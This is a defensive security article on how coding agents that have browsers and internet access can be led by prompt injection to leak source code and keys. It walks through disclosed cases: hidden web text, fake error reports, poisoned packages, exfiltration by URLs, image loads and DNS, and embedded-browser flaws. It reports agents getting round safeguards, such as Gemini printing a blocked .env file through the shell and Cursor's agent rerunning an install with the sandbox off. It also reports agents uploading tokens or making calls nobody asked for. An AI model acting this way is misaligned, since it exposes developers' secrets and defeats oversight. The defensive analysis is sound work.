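# Security risks of coding agents that combine private source code with a browser and internet access

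## What a coding agent with a browser can read, load and send

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code base and runs commands in a loop, using tools provided by the software around it. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Companies run such agents on private source code, and many of them can now open web pages to look things up and to check that a change to a website works. An agent that can read secrets, read text from strangers and make requests to the internet can end up sending the secrets to a stranger, without anyone breaking into the company's machines.

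### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the software around the model that provides its tools and manages what it sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working folder and the developer's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, integers that each stand for a fragment of text, and produces more tokens. These form either a final message or a tool call, a request such as "list the files in this folder". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the developer.

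Everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as the developer's request, and each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. A web page that the agent loaded at its fifth step is still part of the input at its fiftieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

The broadest tool is usually the shell, the command line of the developer's machine. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." This includes running build tools, package managers, scripts and git, the program that records versions of the code. Developers can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs and services. Harnesses often run the shell in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network a process can reach. The sandbox may not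 cover the agent's other tools. Bolin notes that in Codex it applies only to the shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Why front-end work calls for a browser

Reading the source code of a website's front end, the part that runs in the visitor's browser, is not a reliable way to tell whether a button works. A developer therefore starts a dev server, a program that serves the unfinished site at localhost, an address that always refers to the same machine. A test runner executes the project's saved tests and prints which ones failed. Somebody has to check anything the tests don't cover by opening the page and clicking.

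Browser tools let the agent click through web pages itself. Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* describes a cycle in which the agent edits the code, starts the dev server, opens the page, fills in forms, inspects the result and repeats the check after each fix. The browser returns the page's text, screenshots, and errors that the page's scripts have logged to the console. The agent can also run its own automation code for long sequences of clicks. These checks do not replace the test runner. Microsoft's *Build and validate a web app with browser tools* cautions that clicking through a page during a chat does not create a saved test.

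Browser tools have quickly become standard in coding agents, so a developer may have an agent with a browser without having chosen to add one. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) announced that the agent, which works on delegated tasks in the background, could use a browser to reproduce bugs and check its own work. By July 2026, GitHub (2026) had made browser tools generally available in the code editor VS Code, on by default. Anthropic says the agent in the Claude desktop app uses browser tools to check its changes after every edit by default, and can use the same tools on external sites with extra safety checks.

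How much the browser exposes depends on whose session the agent uses. In VS Code, a page the agent opens gets a fresh session, without the cookies that keep the developer signed in elsewhere. A tab the developer chooses to share keeps its cookies and sign-in state. Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026) describes a similar choice. The agent normally gets its own browser instance, but a developer can hand over the current one to debug a page behind a login. The readme of Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* warns that connected programs can inspect and modify any data in that browser.

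### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content the model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses software to assess a CV. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the software to approve it, so the software approves the CV instead of assessing it.

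People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its own safety rules. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", was already complaining about the confusion in 2024 (Willison, 2024). He argued that developers who think the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its vendor will conclude that the problem belongs to the vendor, when the victim of a prompt injection is the user. Some researchers still count certain jailbreaks as prompt injections.

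Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. On this view, a model is like a deputy that less privileged parties can always trick into misusing its privileges.

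Harnesses use tags to mark which parts of the prompt come from the system, the user or a tool, and AI companies train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels hold inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from the tags. They then took a conversation that included a model's own reasoning and put all of it inside user tags. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so the wording had outweighed the tag.

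That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The evidence for a link to actual attacks comes from broader tests. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. That correlation could have other causes, so a further experiment matters more. Ye and colleagues rephrased text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

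Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that safety training makes ChatGPT refuse most of the attacks the company knows of, and that the effective ones now look less like commands and more like the plausible stories con artists tell employees. Such training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it doesn't separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does for a database.

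### How data gets out

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place an attacker can read. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an agent can do this by loading a web address, without an upload or an email. A browser sends a site the address of each page it requests, and sites commonly log those addresses. If an agent loads an address on the attacker's domain with a password added to the end, the attacker can read the password in the log. An embedded image or a link preview can trigger the same request in the background, where the user may never notice it.

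An outbound path is any route by which data can leave the agent's environment. A tool for reading web pages is an outbound path because its requests can carry data. Administrators can narrow these paths with an allowlist, which specifies the only destinations a process may contact.

The browser's own protections only partly limit what an agent can read and send. The same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another site's data, so a news page cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. But the policy generally lets a page send requests to other sites, such as requests for images. It also applies only to scripts on pages, so it does not stop an agent from reading one tab and typing what it found into another, or from reading a file through the shell and putting the contents into a web address.

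### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (June 2025) named the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content here means any text, image or code that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried private data out.

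All three parts of the lethal trifecta are common in coding agents' work. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* list SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), API tokens and unreleased source code as private data. Issues, readmes, web pages and dependency code are untrusted content. Network access, git pushes, pull request comments and package publishing are external communication.

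An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. Without untrusted content, no attacker's instruction reaches the model. Without private data, the model may obey the instruction but has nothing worth sending. If the agent has no outbound path, it can collect every key on the machine and the attacker still receives none of them. Much of the argument's appeal is that it holds no matter how easily the model is tricked.

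Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication covers only data theft. UT Austin describes an email with invisible text that tells an assistant to free up disk space by deleting as many files as it can. That attack needs untrusted text and a shell, but no secrets or network access. In a forum discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to a rival scheme that marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists other possible aims of attackers, including inserting backdoors, corrupting projects and changing an agent's configuration to keep access beyond one session. An agent can also delete the wrong folder with no attacker involved.

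Some of this damage is reversible. Claude Code, for instance, saves a copy of each file before editing it, and git keeps older versions of whatever the developer has committed. Leaking a key can't be undone. A reviewer who spots planted code can remove it, but once a few malicious lines in a payment form reach the live site, they could send customers' card numbers to an attacker long after the agent's session has ended, even if the agent's own network access has been cut off.

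### The checkout page

Suppose a company keeps the source code for its web shop in a private repository, and submitting the checkout form twice creates two orders. Microsoft uses this bug as a sample task for its browser tools. A developer asks an agent to find the cause, fix the bug and confirm the fix in a browser. The agent reads a customer's bug report, searches the source code and starts the dev server. It opens the checkout page on localhost, enters a test card, clicks the button twice and sees two orders. It then changes the code, runs the tests, repeats the clicks, takes a screenshot and opens a pull request. It may also install a missing package or look something up in the payment provider's documentation.

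The table goes through what the agent touches, assuming an ordinary set-up on the developer's own machine with no special restrictions.

| What the agent touches | Private data within reach | Strangers' text that can arrive | Ways for data to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Source code, commit history, internal addresses | Code and readmes copied from other projects, outside contributions | None from reading alone |
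| Settings files and home folder | Payment key, database password, SSH keys | Little, as a rule | None from reading alone |
| Bug report | Customer details | The customer's own words and attached images | A comment in reply |
| Packages and tests | Any file the process can open | Package code, readmes, error messages | Any request the code makes |
| Checkout page on localhost | Test orders, or real ones if the database is a copy | Product reviews, delivery notes, third-party scripts | Images, scripts and form submissions |
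| Payment provider's documentation | None | The whole page | The address the browser requests |
| Git push and pull request | The changed code | Review comments | Commits, branch names, descriptions |

The checkout page comes from the developer's own machine, but it may contain text that other people wrote. If the shop copies its live database into its development one, the page can display product reviews and delivery notes that customers typed, and the agent's browser tool returns them with the rest of the page. OpenAI's *In-app browser*, the guide to a Codex feature for previewing local sites and public pages, tells users to treat page content as untrusted and makes no exception for localhost.

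If the bug appears only for signed-in customers, the developer may share a tab that is already signed in, which would increase the exposure. Microsoft recommends using a test account and disposable data for checks that submit forms or change stored data. If the tab were instead signed in to the shop's live administration site, the agent could also read real customers' orders, and a hostile instruction could lead it to take any action the site allows.

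The agent needs very little of this access to fix the bug. If the checkout page ran entirely on the developer's machine, the agent would need only the source code, a local server and a browser pointed at that server. Many checkout pages don't run entirely locally, because the browser fetches the card form as a script from the payment provider.

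## How a web page or project file can lead an agent to leak code

A leak caused by an attacker usually has three stages: hostile text enters the agent's prompt, the agent reads private data, and that data leaves by an outbound path. These stages match the three parts of the lethal trifecta, so reliably blocking any one of them prevents the leak. In several of the disclosed cases, the tool had a safeguard at one of the stages, but it covered one route and left another open.

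### A leak from start to finish

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, in November 2025. Within about a week, the security company PromptArmor published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which described how a web page could make the agent leak a developer's keys. PromptArmor imagined a developer who wants to connect an application to Oracle business software. The developer gives the agent, which runs on Google's Gemini model, the address of an integration guide found online. Halfway through the guide is a paragraph in one-point type, too small for a person to notice.

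In a commentary with the same title, Willison (2025) quoted a shortened version of the hidden paragraph, which offers a tool to help developers visualise their code. To use the tool, the agent has to supply a summary of the code base, a few code samples and the developer's keys for Amazon's cloud. The request is odd, but it reads like a step in the job the developer asked for.

Gemini collected the code and tried to open the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. Antigravity blocked this because, by default, its agent may not open files that the project excludes from git. Gemini then printed the file with a shell command, which the rule did not cover. It put the keys and code into a web address and instructed the browser subagent, a second agent that operates the browser, to open that address.

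Antigravity also had an allowlist for the browser, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The attacker could therefore read the keys and code in that service's log. No person had to approve any of this, because the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review. The attack needed the browser tools to be on, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't need them.

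### How hostile text gets in

In front-end work, hostile text can reach an agent through the tools it uses to check its own changes, as well as through guides on unfamiliar websites. On the checkout page described earlier, a product review could contain such text. The browser tool may also return text that the page's styling makes too small or faint for a person to see. Scripts from other companies, such as a payment form, a chat widget or an analytics tool, can change the page's text and write messages to the browser console. A developer would not find those messages in the shop's own code, because the other company's server supplies the script when the page loads.

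Error messages are a good place to hide an injection because a debugging agent reads them for advice. In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security published an attack it called "agentjacking", which uses Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites and apps. A website's code often contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports to Sentry. Anyone who looks at the code can use the key to send a fake report. The attacker formats the report to look like Sentry's own advice when the agent receives it through Sentry's MCP server (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). When the developer asks the agent to fix the open errors, the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

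Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled tests, and that 2,388 organisations were exposed. An outsider could send a fake error to any of these organisations, but the figure does not show how many of them let an agent read Sentry. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it has an interest in a large number.

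Malicious text can be more dangerous in a response to an agent's action, such as an error message, than in a file. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied an attacker who controls one live part of a project, such as a back-end service run by another team. They gave agents identical malicious text in a debugging file, a log, and the response to something the agent had just done. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 2.2% of attempts when the text was in the file, 57.8% when it was in the log and 97.8% when it was in the response. This comparison used a research harness and only three kinds of harmful action, so the percentages may not apply to commercial tools. The ordering is still a concern for front-end work, where the agent spends much of its time reacting to responses.

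An agent can also read a stranger's words in test output. When a test fails, the test runner commonly prints the value the test received. If the test uses copied customer data, that value may be a customer's delivery note.

Attackers can also reach the agent through repository files, even when the repository is private. Projects contain readmes and comments copied from elsewhere, and every package the agent installs adds more. Ari Marzouk, a researcher who disclosed over 30 flaws in AI code editors, warned that even file names can contain a prompt injection, according to The Hacker News. Maloyan and Namiot describe attacks through rules files, which contain standing instructions for the agent. An attacker who adds a line to such a file hardly needs to disguise it, because the harness already presents the file as guidance.

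People can't reliably catch malicious instructions by reading the text that contains them. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (Embrace The Red, 2025) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in a ticket from the project tracker Linear, using Unicode characters that screens do not display. The ticket looked ordinary to the developer, but Gemini received the hidden characters and followed the instructions.

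A defender should classify text by who could have written it, regardless of which tool delivers it. For example, a Sentry report arrives through a connection the company set up, but anyone with a web browser could have written its content.

### Running the tests runs other people's code

Code can also leak through a project's packages, without any hostile text. To test a website, the test runner executes the site's code and the packages it depends on. A modern front end can depend on hundreds of packages, most written by people the company doesn't know. Unless a sandbox prevents it, these packages can read any file the developer can read and connect to any server the developer can reach.

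It can also read environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Developers often supply keys this way. If the agent's shell holds the payment provider's key, the test runner normally inherits it, and so does every package that runs inside the test.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a real campaign in which attackers disguised malicious repositories as projects and job-interview exercises built with Next.js, a framework for websites. In some of them, starting the dev server ran a doctored copy of a common JavaScript library, which downloaded and executed more of the attackers' code. In others, starting the back end sent the program's environment variables to the attackers' server. In a third variant, malicious code ran as soon as a developer opened the folder in VS Code and marked it as trusted.

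Microsoft's report is about developers, but an agent asked to check a web page also routinely starts the dev server. The attackers behind a self-spreading program called Miasma targeted agents more directly. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* shows that the malware replaced a project's test command with one that launched the malware. Any developer, agent or automated build system that ran the tests also ran the malware. The malware also added a rule with instructions for agents to run the same malware file to set up the project.

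Even a model that never obeyed hostile text would have launched Miasma through the test command, because running the tests was reasonable. Checking each of the agent's tool calls might not help either, because the call contains only the usual test command and the theft happens inside the program that the command starts.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that settings files in a repository could make Claude Code run shell commands and leak the developer's Anthropic API key when the developer merely opened the project.

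In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, showed how misleading text can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository with ordinary-looking setup notes and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The project's package stopped with an error that named a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script. The script fetched text from a DNS record, which a domain's owner can publish and change at will, and executed that text. This gave the attacker a remote shell, a live command line on the developer's machine.

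Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that the repository contained no malicious code is true only in a narrow sense. A script that executes whatever an outside server returns is a good reason to reject a project, and a careful reviewer could have spotted it. Their stronger point is that the agent followed the setup notes and fixed an error, as many human developers would have done. A scan of the repository could not show what the DNS record would contain when the script ran, and the attacker could change the record without touching the repository.

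Hostile packages were a risk to developers long before agents existed. Agents add to that risk because they may install packages and rerun tests many times in a session that nobody is watching.

### How the agent reaches private data

When the target is source code, the second stage requires no deception, because the developer has already asked the agent to read the code and parts of it are in the prompt when the hostile text arrives. The injection only has to get the agent to repeat what it has read.

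Getting an agent to leak keys and passwords usually takes an extra step, and the tools' safeguards against this have often been narrow. Antigravity blocked its file-reading tool from opening the .env file, but the agent could still print the file from the shell. Such a restriction works only if it covers every way of reading the file, including through programs the agent starts.

Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* (2025) describes how Rehberger got past two other safeguards in OpenHands, a coding agent from All-Hands AI. An instruction on a web page told the agent to find the token it used to sign in to GitHub. The model refused at first, but complied when Rehberger described the token less directly. OpenHands also removed the token from the agent's output, but the filter matched only the token's original form, so encoding it got it through.

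Both safeguards depended on recognising the theft, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack until they fail. Keeping valuable keys off the machine is more dependable, because an agent can't reveal a key that isn't there. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. In the checkout task, the agent would get a test key from the payment provider instead of the live one. A test key doesn't protect the source code, which the agent needs for the job.

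### How the data leaves

A tool that only reads web pages can still send data out in the addresses it requests, though many developers would allow one without much thought. The site can return a normal page, so nothing in the reply shows that the request contained a password.

Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent, had such a tool and let the agent use it without approval. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025), Rehberger placed an instruction at the start of a source file and asked the agent to analyse the file. The agent read the .env file and leaked its contents by including them in the address of a web page it requested. Google based its newer editor, Antigravity, on code licensed from Windsurf, and Rehberger found the same vulnerability there.

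Approving a trusted site can also let an agent leak data. Claude Code's page-reading tool used to approve every address on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the developer. Anyone can publish there, so the approval covered pages an attacker controlled. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes this as a way to send data out and lists versions before 2.1.163 as affected.

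Image loads work on the same principle. If the agent's reply contains a link to an image, the chat window may fetch the image to display it. The OpenHands attack sent data out this way, and Windsurf and Antigravity had the same weakness. An image load can also bypass a sandbox around the agent's commands, because the program displaying the chat makes the request and may run outside the sandbox.

Other programs can also make requests on the agent's behalf. PromptArmor warns that an agent can leak data as soon as it replies through a chat app such as Slack or Telegram, because these apps fetch previews of links in messages. The Hacker News describes a similar flaw that Marzouk found in several code editors. The agent writes a data file that refers to a schema, a description of the file's format, on the attacker's server. The editor then automatically fetches the schema from an address that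 contains the data. The agent itself uses only tools for reading and writing files, which don't look like network tools.

An agent can also leak data through the Domain Name System (DNS), which is less noticeable. Before a computer connects to a named site, it sends a DNS query for the site's numerical address. Other servers pass the query along until it reaches one that answers for the domain. If an attacker runs that server and the agent puts a key into the name it looks up, the attacker can read the key from the query, even if the computer never connects to the site. A full domain name can hold only about 250 characters, which is plenty for a password or an API key but makes DNS a slow way to steal a code base.

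Rehberger demonstrated this against Claude Code in 2025. Claude Code normally asked the developer before running shell commands, but it kept a list of commands considered safe to run without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* recounts that he gave Claude the list and asked it to look for weaknesses. Claude pointed to several network diagnostic commands that all look up domain names. An instruction in a file then made the agent extract an API key and include it in a lookup. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

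An agent with a browser can paste text into a form on an outside site or upload a file. Forms can carry much more data than domain names or URLs can. The browser usually sends a form's contents in the body of the request, so a filter that checks only URLs would miss any secrets in the form.

The other ways an agent can leak code look like normal development work. An agent can push code to a repository, comment on an issue or publish a package, and any of these can contain data from elsewhere on the machine. An attacker needs access to the destination to read that data, but anyone can read a comment on a public issue or a file in a package on a public registry. Blocking the destination is awkward when developers use the same site all day, so a company also has to control which repositories and accounts the agent can write to.

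### What the vendors fixed

In each row of the table, the exit is the route the researchers demonstrated or described. A real attacker could often have chosen another.

| Case | Entry | Private data | Exit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | Text in an analysed file | API key | DNS lookup | Anthropic fixed it in 11 days |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Text in a source file | Secrets in the .env file | Page-reading tool or image load | Windsurf promised fixes but gave no date |
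| OpenHands, 2025 | Web page | GitHub token | Image in the chat | No fix when Rehberger published |
| Antigravity, 2025 | Hidden text in an online guide | Cloud keys and source code | Address opened by the browser subagent | Google listed a known issue it was working to fix |
| Agentjacking, 2026 | Fake error report | Cloud keys, GitHub tokens, git credentials | Connection made by the attacker's code | Sentry filtered one attack text |
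| 0DIN demonstration, 2026 | Setup notes and an error message | Anything the developer's account can read | Remote shell | Researchers gave advice but reported no vendor fix |

Anthropic's repair was the quickest. Rehberger reported the DNS leak on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic told him on 6 June that it had fixed it. The fix is in version 1.0.4 and later. Rehberger had suggested taking the diagnostic commands off the list so the developer would have to approve each one.

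The other two companies Rehberger contacted were slower. Windsurf acknowledged his report of 30 May within days but then stopped answering, so he published about three months later. He withheld the attack text because the flaws were still unfixed. All-Hands AI had known about the OpenHands leak for almost five months when he disclosed it in August 2025. His proposed fix was for the chat window to load images only from trusted domains.

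PromptArmor did not report the Antigravity leak to Google privately, because Google had already acknowledged the risk. Antigravity showed new users a warning about data exfiltration when they first opened it. PromptArmor thought the warning was inadequate for a product that encourages people to leave several agents working in the background, and it was right, because someone who is not watching an agent can't stop it from opening a malicious address.

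Google has since added broader protections. In April 2026, CyberScoop described a secure mode that runs Antigravity's commands in a sandbox and throttles network access. It also reported that researchers had found a way to bypass it, and that Google had patched the bypass. According to a reply in the Google forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1, released in June 2026, added a strict mode that asks for confirmation before the agent accesses certain sensitive folders.

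Responsibility is hardest to assign in the agentjacking case. Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but refused to make a deeper fix, calling it "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one attack text, which an attacker could presumably reword. Sentry has a point, because its service has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers. It could label the text in those reports more clearly as coming from outside, but the agent would still decide whether to run a command it found there.

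The 0DIN demonstration has no single bug to patch either. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the developer what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. That would have exposed their attack to an attentive developer. It would be harder for a test suite with hundreds of packages, because a full account would be far too long to read.

### Leaks without an attacker

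An agent can also leak data while trying to help. If the agent working on the checkout bug can't explain a failed payment, it might paste the server's log into an online log formatter without noticing that the log contains customers' addresses and a session token. To show that its fix works, it might upload a screenshot to a public image host and link to it from the pull request. If the test database is a copy of the live one, the screenshot could show a real customer's order. Even a web search for an error message could reveal the name of an internal server.

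An entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes the upload to an "overeager" model that took initiative the user had not intended. The token went to a company system, so the entry is not evidence of a leak to outsiders. But no attacker prompted the upload, and the same mistake with an outside service would have been a leak.

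In a complaint on Google's forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user says an agent was supposed to repair garbled text and button labels in a Telegram bot. Instead, it read the .env file, printed the bot's secret tokens and used them to contact Telegram, trying to message several chats. The evidence is weak because someone who tried to reproduce the behaviour could not, and the user dated the incident about a week after the post.

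An agent can leak code without any hostile text in its prompt if it has private data, an outbound path and a poor sense of what it may share. A filter that searches incoming pages for malicious instructions won't stop a leak that starts with the developer's own request. Test data, restricted keys and network limits that block the upload reduce the damage whether or not there is an attacker.

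## Flaws found in the browsers built into coding tools

An embedded browser is built into a coding tool and lets the developer or the agent preview and test pages. In 2026, researchers found that several embedded browsers lacked protections that people expect from a browser. Developers may assume that an embedded browser is as safe as an ordinary one because the two look much alike.

An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile, so a page cannot run commands on the user's computer. A web page opened from the user's disk cannot read the user's other files. Only the browser controls what the address bar shows, so a fake bank page cannot display the real bank's address. A separate rule, the same-origin policy, keeps websites from reading each other's data.

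All three get in the way of front-end work. A developer who previews a page saved on the disk may want it to load images and data from the project folder. The agent has to read the page, and being able to send part of it straight to the agent is convenient for the developer. Zorz (2026) reports in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that vendors loosened restrictions in their embedded browsers so that the AI could preview local projects or read a tab.

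### The EMBRACE study

On 29 October 2026, the security company Forever Security published a study of the browsers embedded in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. The company called the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one. The researchers tested whether the vendors' changes had broken any of the three guarantees, and found that one of them failed in each product.

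In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page could read files all over the developer's disk. Forever describes a project that looks like a dull financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up by following the readme, and the agent replies with a link to a page in the project folder. When the developer clicks the link, a script in the page reads the disk and sends what it finds to the attacker, without the developer seeing anything unusual.

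On Forever's own machine, the script collected SSH keys, .env files and tokens for npm, the registry where JavaScript developers publish packages. A stolen npm token can let an attacker publish malicious code under the developer's name. The agent never opened these files, so a rule limiting which files the agent could read would not have prevented the theft.

Codex did not confine local pages to a folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined them to the project folder, but their check covered only the page itself and missed something else the page could start. Antigravity's rule against reading the .env file had a similar gap.

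In Cursor, a web page could get a command to run on the developer's computer. The embedded browser let any page put text into the agent's input box. Forever's test page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid an instruction behind it. The agent asked to install a package, the developer pressed Enter, and the package's installation script opened the calculator. An attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges.

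Cursor's sandbox first blocked the installation. The agent then reran the command with the sandbox turned off, although nothing on the page had told it to. The researchers said the attack's success depended on the model. But because the agent could turn the sandbox off, it offered little protection beyond the developer's chance to refuse.

Copilot's flaw was in the address bar. A page could report a false address to the preview, which might then display the address of GitHub's sign-in page above a page on the attacker's site. Copilot also gave the false address to the agent, so an agent told to stay on trusted sites could not have relied on the address to check whether it was on one. The flaw could have exposed data only if the developer or the agent entered it on the fake page.

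| Tool | Guarantee that failed | What the developer had to do | What an attacker could get | Forever's report | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | Open a page and press Enter | Control of programs on the computer | 10 September | Cursor fixed it on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Open a page and believe the address | Anything entered on the fake page | None before the fix | GitHub fixed it on 13 October |
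| Codex | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a file in the project | Keys, tokens and private documents | 27 July | No fix |
| VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a file in the project | Keys, tokens and private documents | 10 September | No fix; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | Click a link to a file in the project | Keys, tokens and private documents | 23 July | Unclear |

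Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, found no fixes in the release notes of VS Code 1.144.0 and Codex 0.166.0, released on 28 and 29 October. Later versions may have fixed either flaw. Anthropic's public release notes did not mention the flaw in Claude Desktop, and neither Anthropic nor Forever said whether a fix existed. GitHub's fix is in Copilot version 1.1.29. Cursor published no security notice and did not name the version that contains its fix, so its users could only install the latest version.

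### The dispute over workspace trust

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, citing workspace trust, a prompt that asks the developer to declare a project folder safe before the tool runs its contents. On this view, someone who opens a stranger's project and trusts it has already accepted the risk.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that everybody clicks "Trust" because "not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable". In practice, Weizman said, "that prompt provides zero protection to the user."

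The vendors' point is reasonable, because once a developer trusts a project and runs its tests, a malicious package can read the same keys without any flaw in the browser. Weizman's answer is about how people behave and does not really address this.

The products' design is a better argument against the vendors. VS Code and Claude Desktop both tried to confine local pages to the project folder, which would make little sense if trusting a project meant giving its pages access to the whole disk. A developer may also trust a project enough to run its tests in a sandbox, but not enough to expose the home folder. Test runners can save their results as web pages, and a hostile package inside the sandbox could add a script to one. If the developer opened that page in an embedded browser outside the sandbox, the script could read files that the package could not.

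Anthropic's response was inconsistent. Noma Security reported the same flaw the day after Forever did, and Anthropic accepted Noma's report as valid. Anthropic did not answer questions from the news site The Register. OpenAI never replied to Forever, but told The Register that it knew about the problem and was working on a solution, according to Cornelißen.

Forever sells software that monitors AI agents on employees' computers, so it gains customers when companies worry about such flaws. Cornelißen calls the report partly an advertisement but also says it documents the technical details clearly. Evidence from other companies also supports the findings. GitHub fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever reported it, Noma found the Claude Desktop flaw independently, and OpenAI acknowledged the Codex flaw. Microsoft declined the VS Code report because of who it considers responsible, without denying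 that the page can read the files.

Weizman had found real flaws before. In September, *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) described BragJack, Weizman's demonstration that a malicious browser extension could take over the AI assistants in five browsing products. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and the work earned more than $20,000 in bug bounties. The attack required the extension to be in the browser already, so it would not work in a test browser without extensions.

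On 4 November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. A browser extension that controlled the Claude website on one computer could make Claude Desktop run code on another computer signed in to the same account. An extension in an employee's home browser could therefore endanger a work laptop, even if the laptop's own browser had no malicious extension. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

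An embedded browser can also be unsafe because it is out of date. Browser makers regularly patch flaws that let a hostile page crash the browser or run code, but a coding tool gets those patches only when its vendor updates the browser inside it. In an earlier demonstration, the security company OX Security used a link to make Cursor open a hostile page, which crashed part of the program. The company counted at least 94 known vulnerabilities in Cursor's outdated browser components and warned that attackers could use such flaws to run code and steal source code or keys, though its demonstration caused only a crash. Cursor may have updated these components since then.

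### How a web page can reach services on localhost

A developer's computer often runs several services at localhost, such as the dev server, a database and debugging tools. Some of them do not ask for a password, because only programs on the same computer can connect. But the browser is one of those programs, and it runs scripts from the internet. Local services therefore often check the origin of a connection, meaning the website whose script opened it, and refuse any origin except localhost.

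In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack in which a hostile web page uses an agent's browser to reach a local service. Microsoft found it in AutoGen Studio, its own interface for building and trying out AI agents. AutoGen Studio accepts requests at a localhost address to start MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools.

Three weaknesses made the attack possible. AutoGen Studio relied on the origin check to keep websites out, but Microsoft found that the check did not stop a page in the agent's browser. AutoGen Studio also skipped the login check for requests to start MCP servers, even if the developer had turned logins on. Finally, the request could specify which program to start, and AutoGen Studio did not check that the program was an MCP server.

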